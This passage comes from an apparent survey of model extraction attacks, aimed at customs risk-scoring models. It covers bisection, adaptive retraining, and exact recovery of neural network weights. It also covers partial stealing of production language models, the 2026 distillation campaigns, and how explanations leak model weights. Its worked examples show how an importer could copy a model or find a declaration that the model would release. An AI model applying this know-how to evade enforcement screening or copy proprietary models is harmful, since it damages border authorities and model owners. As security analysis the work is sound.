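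The method assumes that the model is linear, that its features are continuous, and that the attacker can submit any combination of values. In the example, the second feature had to go down to −1.5, which is impossible if it is a weight in tonnes. The attacker could instead start from the flagged side, at (2.667, 0, 0), and reach the boundary at +1.5. The model must also stay the same throughout. If the customs office changes its cut-off between two steps, the attacker combines distances to two different boundaries and gets a wrong answer.

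Yes-or-no features are a more serious obstacle because they have no intermediate values to bisect. A feature with a small weight changes the label only if the other features bring the total to just short of the threshold. Finding such a combination can amount to the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a yes-or-no feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Country and commodity codes usually become yes-or-no features, so the bisection method doesn't work for much of a customs model. The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case, though, and someone who only wants to evade a model doesn't need to know every weight.

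### Training a copy on labels

A more general approach is to collect labelled inputs and train a copy on them, as the owner would train a model on real data. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the inputs:

- Uniform retraining draws all of them at random from the feature space.
- Line-search retraining uses bisection to find inputs close to the target's decision boundary. It trains a copy on these inputs instead of solving for weights, so the target need not be linear.
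- Adaptive retraining proceeds in rounds. With a budget of 1,000 queries and ten rounds, the attacker would label 100 random inputs, train a first copy, choose 100 new inputs along that copy's own boundary, have the target label them, and train again.

An attacker learns more by querying inputs along the copy's boundary, where the copy is least certain. Suppose the target uses a single feature, price, and flags prices below some threshold between €0 and €100. Locating the threshold to within ten cents takes about 2,000 random queries, because most fall far from the threshold and reveal nothing new. It takes only ten if the attacker always queries the middle of the range that could still contain the threshold.

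| Target | Method | Average queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | Bisection (Lowd and Meek) | 2,050 | Close to exact |
| Two-class logistic regression | Adaptive retraining | 827 | Over 99% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | Adaptive retraining | 26,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | Retraining, any strategy | 108,200 | 99.16% (test), 98.24% (uniform) |

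Extracting the two-class models took 41 queries on average when the API returned scores, and 20 to 50 times as many when it didn't. At Amazon's prices, that raises the cost from less than a cent to between 8 and 21 cents. The same increase would matter far more to an importer, who has to send a consignment for each query.

Adaptive retraining gave better copies than bisection when queries were scarce. Once the budget was large enough to search along every feature, which took 5,650 queries for the largest model, bisection was clearly better. But bisection fails if the service converts categorical fields into yes-or-no features, because the attacker then cannot move along those features freely. Adaptive retraining lost almost no accuracy under this restriction. That makes it the more relevant attack for customs, where queries are indirect, but Tramèr and colleagues did not study indirect queries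 thoroughly.

Models with more than two classes have several boundaries, and the bisection method doesn't apply to them. Adaptive retraining needed about 100 queries per unknown weight, up to 65,000 in total. Line searches were no better than random inputs for these models, perhaps because the attacker had to divide the searches among the boundaries.

For small neural networks, neither line searches nor adaptive retraining did much better than random inputs. The copies took 20 times as many queries as with scores and were slightly less faithful. One possible reason is that adaptive retraining only refines the boundaries that the copy already has. If the copy has missed a flagged region altogether, it is confidently wrong there, and the attacker sends no queries to correct it. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone would save money by copying a network this way. An evader isn't trying to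 save on fees, however, so this doubt shouldn't reassure an authority much. (Recovering a deep network's weights exactly from labels is a different problem and needs other methods.)

### Extraction as active learning

Adaptive retraining borrows from active learning, which tries to reduce the number of labels needed for training by choosing which inputs to label. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue that extraction is very nearly the same problem. Suppose an active-learning algorithm can make up its own inputs and, after q labels, reaches an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. An attacker can run the algorithm unchanged, using the target model to supply the labels, and get an equally good copy with q queries. Any advance in this kind of active learning therefore also improves model extraction.

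They tested the idea on linear models. One algorithm approximately tracks the set of weights that fit the labels so far, and constructs each new input so that its label will shrink that set quickly. For a model with 64 features, 900 labels were enough to bring the copy's weights within 0.0001 of the target's, after scaling both sets to length one. No method could guarantee that precision with fewer than about 840 labels, because scaling leaves 63 free numbers, each of which needs about 13.3 bits, and a label gives at most one bit. On a smaller model, built on breast cancer data, the algorithm took 400 labels, while Lowd and Meek's method took more than 900 and produced a less precise copy.

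Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked support vector machines with curved boundaries, which Tramèr and colleagues had copied by adaptive retraining. At each step of their version, the attacker generates many random inputs and submits only the one closest to the current copy's boundary. This cut the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 224, but accuracy fell by 3 to 4 percentage points on three of the four datasets. The largest saving was on the income data, where 48 queries gave 98.2% accuracy. Those 48 labels carry at most 48 bits, less than half a bit per feature, so the copy cannot have learned how each feature matters. It probably did well because a few features decide most cases, or because one label is much more common than the other.

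Active learning does not always reduce the number of queries. For some targets, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, as it does with random inputs, rather than log(1/ε). Suppose a model flags only prices between €20.00 and €20.10. Every query outside that band returns "release", so the attacker cannot start a binary search until one lands inside it, which takes about 1,000 random queries between €0 and €100. Lowd and Meek avoid this difficulty by assuming that the attacker already has a flagged input. A smuggler who has been caught also has one, but it reveals only one of the patterns that the model flags.

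Another drawback is that the chosen inputs suit the type of model the attacker assumed. Labels gathered to refine a linear copy may be a poor basis for training a tree, so an attacker who guesses the wrong type can need extra queries. This is less of a problem with random inputs, which the attacker can reuse for any type.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses the link with active learning to question the low query counts in the extraction literature. If extraction and active learning are the same problem, active-learning researchers should be able to train models with equally few labels, but they report less impressive results. The paper attributes most of the difference to the data the attackers already had. This objection applies less to the attacks on linear models, which used random or constructed inputs, than to attacks such as that of Magara and colleagues, who gave the attacker a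 sample of realistic data. An importer has realistic data, but only about its own trade.

### Noisy answers

Bisection depends on every label being right. After one wrong label the search continues in the wrong half and never returns, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that Lowd and Meek's method works only without noise. An owner might therefore think of flipping some labels on purpose. (Random inspections have a similar effect, but they only turn "release" into "inspect".)

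Suppose the server flips each label with probability ρ, independently each time. The attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and take the majority answer. If 10% of labels are wrong, five repetitions give the right answer 99% of the time. If 40% are wrong, it takes about 130. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that whenever ρ is below one half, an attack that needs q queries without noise can succeed with

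8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, with a probability of failure of at most 2δ. The cost rises steeply as ρ approaches one half, at which point the labels contain no information, but they would then be useless to honest users too.

Attackers can need far fewer queries than this formula suggests. With q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, it gives about 1.8 million. An algorithm designed for noisy labels copied the 64-feature model with 36,546 queries, or $3.65 at Amazon's price. That number is again near the information limit. A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits, so the 840 bits would take at least 29,000 queries. The noise made the attack take about 40 times as many queries, but the owner would have had to give every user wrong answers 40% of the time.

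Majority voting also requires fresh noise on every query. If the server always gives the same wrong label for the same input, repeating the query reveals nothing new. An importer also has to send another consignment each time it repeats a query.

Noise hinders an attacker more if the server concentrates it near the decision boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues in which the server draws a model at random for each query from a family of similar linear models. The models agree on clear cases, so ordinary users notice little, but they disagree close to the boundary, where the label becomes almost random. Active-learning algorithms send most of their queries there, and the ones that had worked against simple noise failed against this defence.

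A much cruder attack succeeded. The attacker has the model label inputs drawn at random in all directions around a central point, then adds up the flagged inputs and subtracts the rest. Most of these inputs lie far enough from the boundary to get a reliable label, and the sum points roughly in the direction of the weights. The attack took up to 10,000 queries to bring the weights within about 0.1 of the target's, and about 10 million to bring them within 0.001. So a precise copy takes a very large number of queries under this defence, but a rough one is still feasible. A rough copy may be enough for an evader who can stay well clear of the boundary.

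### Trees and other models for tabular data

Much less is known about copying tree-based models from labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues did not try it. They expected retraining to work badly because the usual algorithms build a tree greedily, fixing each question before considering the next. Sander and colleagues found that the path-finding attack is unreliable without scores.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a form of active learning in which the attacker decides which random inputs to submit. For each input, the attacker compares the tree that best fits the earlier answers with the best-fitting tree that would label the input differently. If the two fit about equally well, the label would help to choose between them, so the attacker submits the input. Otherwise they submit it only with a small probability, and give the answer extra weight to make up for the similar inputs they skipped.

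| Dataset | Queries with scores (path-finding) | Queries with labels only | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Steak Survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |
| Iris (flowers) | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| GSS Survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |

On the two large datasets, extraction without scores took 13 times as many queries. The copies were about as accurate as their targets or more accurate, but an evader needs a copy that makes the same decisions as the target, which accuracy doesn't measure. The steak copy is 21 percentage points more accurate than its target, so the two must disagree on at least 21% of inputs. Even the GSS trees, which are nearly equal in accuracy, could disagree on as many as 42%. These results show that an attacker can train a useful tree from labels, but not that the tree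 would be a faithful copy.

Recent work on tabular models often gives the attacker more than labels. For example, the results on trees and linear models in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) rely on counterfactual explanations. The attack on random forests by Magara and colleagues made little use of scores, so its agreement of 73% to 91% is probably close to what an attacker with labels and some realistic data can expect.

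An attacker without realistic data has to invent inputs, and *TabKD* (2026) explains why this is hard for tree ensembles. The usual technique, developed for images, trains a second network to generate inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. The generator improves by following the slope of the target's output, but a tree ensemble's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The same is true of any model if the attacker sees only labels. TabExtractor (2025) avoids this problem by searching for inputs with the most uncertain outcome. *TabKD* objects that this method doesn't cover combinations of features systematically and, with many features, tends to produce the same kinds of input repeatedly.

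Combinations matter because a customs rule may apply only to, for example, low-priced goods from one country, and a copy trained without any such declaration will miss the rule. If a form has 20 fields and the attacker divides each into ten ranges or groups, there are 19,000 possible pairs of values from different fields, and each declaration contains 190 of them. Any two fields have 100 combinations, and a declaration contains only one of these, so covering every pair takes at least 100 declarations. Covering every combination of three fields takes at least 1,000, and of four at least 10,000.

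## Copying neural networks

Tramèr and colleagues copied small neural networks by adjusting a copy until its scores matched the target's. Later research on larger networks has two aims. One is exact recovery, in which researchers work out the target's weights one neuron at a time to produce a functionally equivalent copy. This has so far worked only for networks that are small by commercial standards. The other is imitation, in which researchers train a new network on the target's answers. Imitation scales to the largest commercial models, but the copy still gives different answers from the original on some inputs.

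### Recovering one hidden layer exactly

Exact attacks rely on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function max(t, 0). In the most common type of network, each neuron, or hidden unit, applies this function to its weighted total t. The neuron is off while its total is negative and on while it is positive. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function, so its score rises or falls at a constant rate as one feature changes. The rate jumps when a neuron switches, and researchers call an input where this happens a critical point.

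Take a toy customs network with two features and two neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) + ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ + 5).

The attacker receives exact scores and can submit any values. Jagielski and colleagues recover such a network in five steps.

1. The attacker looks for a critical point by holding x₂ at 0 and varying x₁. Near x₁ = 0 the score is 5 and falls by 1 per unit. Near x₁ = 4 it is 13 and rises by 5 per unit. If there is only one bend in between, it must be where the two lines meet, at x₁ = 2, and the score there must be 3. One more query confirms this. The search takes five queries, however precise the result.
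2. At (2, 0), the attacker measures how much the slope jumps in each direction. It jumps by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂, so the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. Its total is zero at (2, 0), so it must be 2x₁ + x₂ − 4, or a multiple of that.
3. The second neuron has a critical point at (5, 0), where the slope jumps by 1 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂. The jumps reveal only the sizes of the weights. When the attacker changes both features together, the slope jumps by 2 instead of 4, so the weights must have opposite signs.
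4. The attacker still doesn't know on which side the second neuron is on, because −x₁ + 3x₂ + 5 and x₁ − 3x₂ − 5 are zero at the same inputs. They move away from (5, 0) in a direction that leaves the first neuron's total unchanged. At (5.1, −0.2) the score is still 18, but at (4.9, 0.2) it is 18.7, so the neuron is on there. The first neuron gets the same test.
5. The score is linear in the outputs of the two neurons, so the attacker can solve for the remaining weights, 3 and 1, as with logistic regression.

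The fourth step requires changing one neuron's total without changing the others, which is generally possible only if the network has at least as many features as neurons.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 151,000 queries and one with 100,000 took 1.2 million, about 12 queries per parameter each. The smaller copies gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images, and the largest differed on two. For bigger networks, occasional errors in measuring the slope made the copies inaccurate, so the researchers corrected them with ordinary training. With this correction, a copy with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31% fidelity after 4.8 million queries.

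No attack of this kind can work on every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network can be active only in a region so small that finding it takes a number of queries exponential in the network's width. This is the same problem as the narrow price band in the previous section, but with many features at once.

### Deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to several hidden layers. It treats the target as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. The attacker recovers the first layer, computes its outputs offline, and then attacks the second layer as if it were the first.

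| Hidden layers | Input features | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 neurons) | 784 | 25,120 | 602,000 |
| 1 (128 neurons) | 784 | 100,480 | 3.0 million |
| 2 (10 and 10) | 10 | 210 | 66,000 |
| 2 (40 and 20) | 80 | 4,020 | 371,000 |
| 3 (20, 10 and 10) | 40 | 1,110 | 228,000 |

The copies were extremely precise. For the network with 4,020 parameters, no score from the copy differed from the original's by more than a trillionth. But to make the copies, the attacker had to know the number and size of the layers, submit arbitrary inputs, and receive complete scores computed with 64-bit precision.

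The main obstacle to attacking larger networks was finding the side on which each neuron is active. The attacker doesn't directly control what enters the second layer, so the test in step four often fails there. When it failed, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of sides. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, but a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶, too many for any computer to try.

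*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle. Its main technique starts at a critical point and nudges the input in two opposite directions, chosen so that one neuron's total changes a lot and the others' change little. The neuron passes the change on to the output only if it is on. Other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 inputs and compares the results statistically. On an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment covered only the signs and relied on the 2020 method for the rest of each neuron's weights.

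"Polynomial time" means the work grows as a power of the number of neurons instead of doubling with each added neuron. The attack may still need many queries.

### Recovering a network from labels

All these attacks measure slopes, which an attacker who sees only labels cannot do directly but can do indirectly through the decision boundary. If the toy customs office inspects everything that scores above 18, the boundary follows the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 10 while the second neuron is off. At (5, 0) the neuron switches on, and the boundary turns onto the line 5x₁ + 6x₂ = 25. An attacker who follows the boundary by bisection can detect this turn without seeing a score.

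An earlier label-only attack by Chen and colleagues had to guess the signs and had worked only on networks with up to four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, used the bends in the decision boundary to recover both the weights and the signs. They extracted an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Withholding scores therefore does not fully protect a network of this size if the attacker can submit unlimited inputs. The attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that never affects the shape of the boundary.

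A neuron that almost never switches is a more serious problem. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, show that a single neuron that is nearly always on can stop the attack until the attacker recovers its weights. Seeing it switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so the label-only attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. They propose a cross-layer method to get around this. *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers signs from labels with fewer errors and no exponential search. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address the need to know the target's structure in advance.

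These attacks still target networks much smaller than the large ones in deployment. The target in the 2024 experiment has about a million parameters and classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas an image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues imitated has 193 million. Recovering that classifier exactly would take 2.3 billion queries even at 12 queries per parameter, the rate for a single hidden layer.

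If a customs office uses a neural network on declaration data, the network might well be small enough to recover. The inputs would then be a bigger obstacle than the network's size, because these attacks, like bisection, need features that the attacker can change freely and by tiny amounts.

### Training an imitation

An attacker can imitate a network without knowing its structure, whether or not it uses ReLUs. The attacker collects inputs, submits them, and trains another network on the answers. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz found that the inputs need not come from the target's own field. They sent general photographs to specialised image classifiers and trained copies on the probabilities that came back. One target, which sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object, had an accuracy of about 79%, and its copy reached about 75% after 60,000 queries. They also estimated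 that a usable copy of a commercial image-analysis service would cost as little as $30.

Truong, Maini and colleagues used no real images in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021). A generator network, of a kind that works poorly with tree ensembles, produced the images. The copies reached 0.99 times the target's accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after 20 million.

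Jagielski and colleagues got the same 0.92 on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries. Their attacker had the target's 50,000 training images without their labels, and used a method that also learns from its own guesses about the unlabelled images. The target networks were not identical, but an 80,000-fold difference in queries suggests that the copy learned mostly from the images and very little from the target.

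Jagielski and colleagues also used imitation to copy a much larger model, a classifier with 193 million parameters trained on a billion Instagram images. They submitted 1.3 million public images to it and trained a copy with 96.2% fidelity, by a lenient measure that compares each model's top five predictions. With a tenth of the queries, fidelity was 88.2%.

Randomness in training limits a copy's fidelity. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. When Jagielski and colleagues gave the copy of a clothing classifier the same starting weights and order of examples as the target, fidelity on ordinary test images rose only from 93.4% to 93.7%. On images altered to mislead the target, fidelity was 73.6%. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processors, which don't always perform calculations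 in the same order.

Fidelity can exceed 93%. On house numbers, which are easier to classify than clothing, a copy trained with 4,000 queries reached 97.6%. The original clothing classifier was right only about 90% of the time, and copies tend to disagree with the original on unusual inputs.

None of these experiments involved the neural networks that border agencies would most obviously use, such as those for recognising faces or analysing cargo X-rays. The face recogniser that Tramèr and colleagues copied had no hidden layer and distinguished only 40 people. Ordinary image classifiers are a poor guide to how easily someone could copy a cargo scanner's model. In the experiments, the attacker sets every pixel and gets an answer for that exact image. To query a scanner's model, someone would have to pack a container, and the image would depend on how the goods lie and how the machine is set.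 Each query would be expensive, and the only answer might be an officer's decision.

### Recovering part of a language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly scoring every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To compute the scores, it condenses the text so far into a fixed-length list of numbers, then multiplies the list by a final matrix that has one row for each token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix from commercial models.

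The attack uses the fact that h is much smaller than the number of tokens. Suppose h is 3 and there are 50,000 tokens. Each answer is then a list of 50,000 scores, and every list is a weighted sum of the same three lists. After three independent answers, the attacker can write any fourth as a combination of them. With a real model, the attacker collects answers until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent answers is h. The same answers determine the matrix, except for a change of coordinates that no query can reveal.

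For less than $20, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also found the exact h of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. The attack depended on detailed scores from the API and revealed nothing about the weights in the layers below. It applied the linear algebra that Tramèr and colleagues had used on logistic regression to the one linear part of a language model.

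### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A competitor can't recover all the weights of such a model, but it doesn't need them. It can train its own model on the target's written answers, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale without permission.

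In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. A White House memorandum of 23 April made a similar allegation against entities "principally based in China", according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank.

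In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI broadened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

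OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post of 30 September, describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the text a model generates before its final answer, which the company withholds from users. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It found related activity across more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all the activity. A second post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on 20 November and described stronger protections. By then OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and it attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI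 dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

China rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to another Tom's Hardware article, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

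The numbers of exchanges and accounts, and the links to particular companies, come from the accusers. Only the companies that run the models have the logs, and they have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic used its post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many of the attempts succeeded.

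The agencies' advisory adds some support, but at least one detail in it cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Large-scale distillation plausibly took place, since several companies report similar activity. It is much less certain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models' abilities, because a count of exchanges doesn't show what a model learned from them.

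### Language models and enforcement models

The buyers of 16 million answers got far more information from each one than an importer gets from customs. A language model's answer can contain hundreds of words of explanation or working computer code, all of which can be used for training. A customs label carries at most one bit, so 16 million labels would fit into two megabytes. OpenAI tested whether richer answers make better copies by training two versions of one model, one on another model's full reasoning and the other on what ordinary users can see. The version trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tasks, but OKDiario reports that after further training it stayed ahead only with the largest computing budget tested.

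The campaigns also had a different goal from an evader's. A company that distils a language model wants a capable product, so it needs what Jagielski and Papernot call accuracy rather than fidelity. The campaigns are therefore not evidence that an evader can get a faithful copy through imitation.

Open access also makes it easier to keep up with changes to the target model. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A customs office doesn't announce that it has replaced its model, so an importer who had collected labels for a year might not notice that half of them came from the old one.

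Pooling would be easier for importers to adopt. The accused companies allegedly spread their queries over thousands of accounts, and Tom's Hardware reports that developers also buy logs of other people's conversations with American models, which give them answers without submitting any queries. Importers could similarly combine their records of past inspections, and no single declaration would look unusual. However, they couldn't choose the inputs, so they couldn't use the efficient methods based on bisection and would have to train an imitation on records of whatever goods they had happened to ship.

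## How explanations make extraction easier

An importer learns at most one bit from a decision to inspect or release a consignment. If the customs office also gives reasons, as the law sometimes requires, the importer learns more, because the reasons depend on the model's weights or thresholds. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations. Thirteen copy the model, and most of the others try to find out about the people in the data. Feature attributions, gradients and counterfactuals are the explanations that matter most for copying.

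### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. One common method, SHAP, divides the difference between this score and the average score among the features. Another, LIME, alters the input many times, records how the output changes, fits a small linear model to the results, and gives that model's weights as the explanation.

If the target is itself linear, SHAP values nearly reveal its weights. When the method treats the features as independent, the value for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average. The earlier customs model had weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the office explains the model's total (before the sigmoid), and the first feature averages 1. A declaration with x₁ = 3 then gets an attribution of 2.4 for that feature, and one with x₁ = 4 gets 3.6. The difference, 1.2, is the weight. If every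 feature differs between the two declarations, an attacker can recover all the weights from two explained decisions, whether the model has three features or 300. The attacker can then find the intercept from a single score or a short bisection. Commercial services generally return approximate SHAP values, as Oksuz and colleagues note, so a real copy would be less exact.

Attributions reveal a tree's thresholds less directly, but they can show an attacker which features to vary. AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by the same three researchers, uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter near an input, varies them, and trains a copy on the labels the model returns. With 100 queries, it closely copied a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data. Complex trees required larger and more varied samples, and attributions for single pixels contained too little information to help copy image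 models.

Many studies add explanations and introduce a new attack at the same time, so it is often hard to tell how much the explanations contribute to the results. Oksuz and colleagues single out a cleaner comparison by Yan and colleagues, who trained copies of image classifiers with and without attributions. The attributions raised the copies' accuracy by 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

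### Gradients

The gradient lists how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. Developers often use it to highlight the pixels that mattered most in an image. For a logistic regression with score p, the gradient equals p(1 − p) times the weights. In the customs model, the declaration (1, 1, 1) scores 0.25 and has a gradient of (0.225, −0.150, 0.094). Dividing the gradient by p(1 − p), about 0.187, gives the weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and the intercept can then be calculated from the score. Recovering the model therefore takes one query instead of the four needed when the API returns only scores.

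*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In the toy network from the previous section, the gradient is (−1, 3) just before the first neuron switches on and (5, 6) just after. The difference, (6, 3), gives the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to 1. A gradient explanation already contains the slopes that Jagielski and colleagues needed several queries to measure.

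Milli and colleagues prove that when an API returns gradients, extracting a network with h neurons takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features it has, provided that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others'. Without gradients, extracting a network with d features takes at least on the order of d × h queries, because the network has that many weights and each query returns only one number.

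They also trained copies of image classifiers, with and without gradients.

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of only about ten. The attacks without gradients received scores, so the saving would presumably be greater compared with attacks that receive only labels. These figures are for copies that reached a given accuracy, and Milli and colleagues did not measure fidelity.

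An attacker who sees scores can also estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes one extra query per feature. A gradient explanation gives this attacker no new information, but it can save many queries. In tests on CIFAR-10 that Oksuz and colleagues cite, an attack without real images took 20 million queries to reach 81% accuracy, and a version with gradients took 2.5 million.

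Gradients are probably a minor concern for authorities. A decision tree's output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is nearly always zero. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) also says that people find feature-based explanations hard to understand and that counterfactuals are easier to follow.

### How one counterfactual can reveal a linear model

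A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the decision. Suppose a model flags x if w·x + β > 0, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The office inspects x and returns x', the closest input to x, by straight-line distance, that it would have released.

1. The input x' lies on the decision boundary. If it lay beyond the boundary, the line from x to x' would cross the boundary earlier, at a point closer to x.
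2. The change x' − x is parallel to w. Any change consists of a part parallel to w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles leaves w·x as it was, so it lengthens the change without bringing the input closer to the boundary. The shortest change has no such part.
3. The attacker can therefore use x − x' as the weights and choose the intercept that puts x' on the boundary.

Suppose a model with two features flags a declaration if 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 22. An attacker who doesn't know this rule submits (5, 8). The office inspects the goods and explains that the closest declaration it would have released is (2, 4). Subtracting (2, 4) from (5, 8) gives (3, 4), so the boundary has the form 3x₁ + 4x₂ = c. Since (2, 4) lies on it, c = 22. The attacker can now predict that the model will release (3, 3), which gives 21, and flag (4, 3), which gives 24.

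The same argument works for 100 features. The counterfactual then consists of 100 precise numbers, so the limit of one bit per label doesn't apply to it. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for every distance measure that is differentiable away from zero. The attacker learns the weights only up to a common scale, so the copy reproduces the labels but not the scores.

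A smuggler might not bother with the copy, because x' is already a declaration that the model releases.

### What breaks the derivation

The derivation fails if the office measures distance differently, for example by minimising the sum of the changes to the features. The counterfactual then changes only the feature with the largest weight, so the counterfactual for (5, 8) is (5, 1.75). This gives the attacker one point on the boundary and shows that the second weight is at least as large as the first. But a second query at (1, 8) returns (1, 4.75), and the line through the two points is the boundary. For a model with d features, Otto and colleagues' method normally needs d + 1 counterfactuals of this kind, the same as the number of scores needed to copy a logistic regression.

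An office might also divide each feature by its typical spread before measuring distance, so that tonnes and euros become comparable. An attacker who doesn't know the spreads would get the wrong weights from a single query and would need more boundary points.

Rounding distorts the estimated weights most when x is close to the boundary. The exact counterfactual for (3, 4) is (2.64, 3.52). If the office rounds down to whole units, it returns (2, 3), and the weights appear to be equal. For (50, 60), the exact counterfactual is (5.84, 1.12), which rounds down to (5, 1) and gives a weight ratio of 0.76, close to the true 0.75. An attacker who can submit extreme inputs therefore loses little accuracy to rounding, but an importer with ordinary declarations could lose a lot.

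Many explanation tools use a shortcut or prefer an input that resembles a real case, rather than searching for the closest counterfactual. The counterfactual they return can lie well beyond the boundary, in a direction unrelated to the weights. It still gives the attacker an extra labelled input, and the attacker can find a boundary point by bisecting between the original input x and the counterfactual x'. If the tool returns an actual record, it may also disclose another firm's declaration.

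Categorical features, such as country of origin, can't change by small amounts. If an importer learns that customs would have released the same goods from another country, it knows that switching countries lowers the total enough to cross the boundary, but not by how much. A feature that the explanation may not alter, such as a company's compliance record, doesn't appear in x' − x, so the explanation doesn't reveal its weight. Otto and colleagues' results cover neither case. For a customs model with thousands of country and commodity codes, the one-query attack is therefore mostly a theoretical worst case.

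### Training copies on counterfactuals

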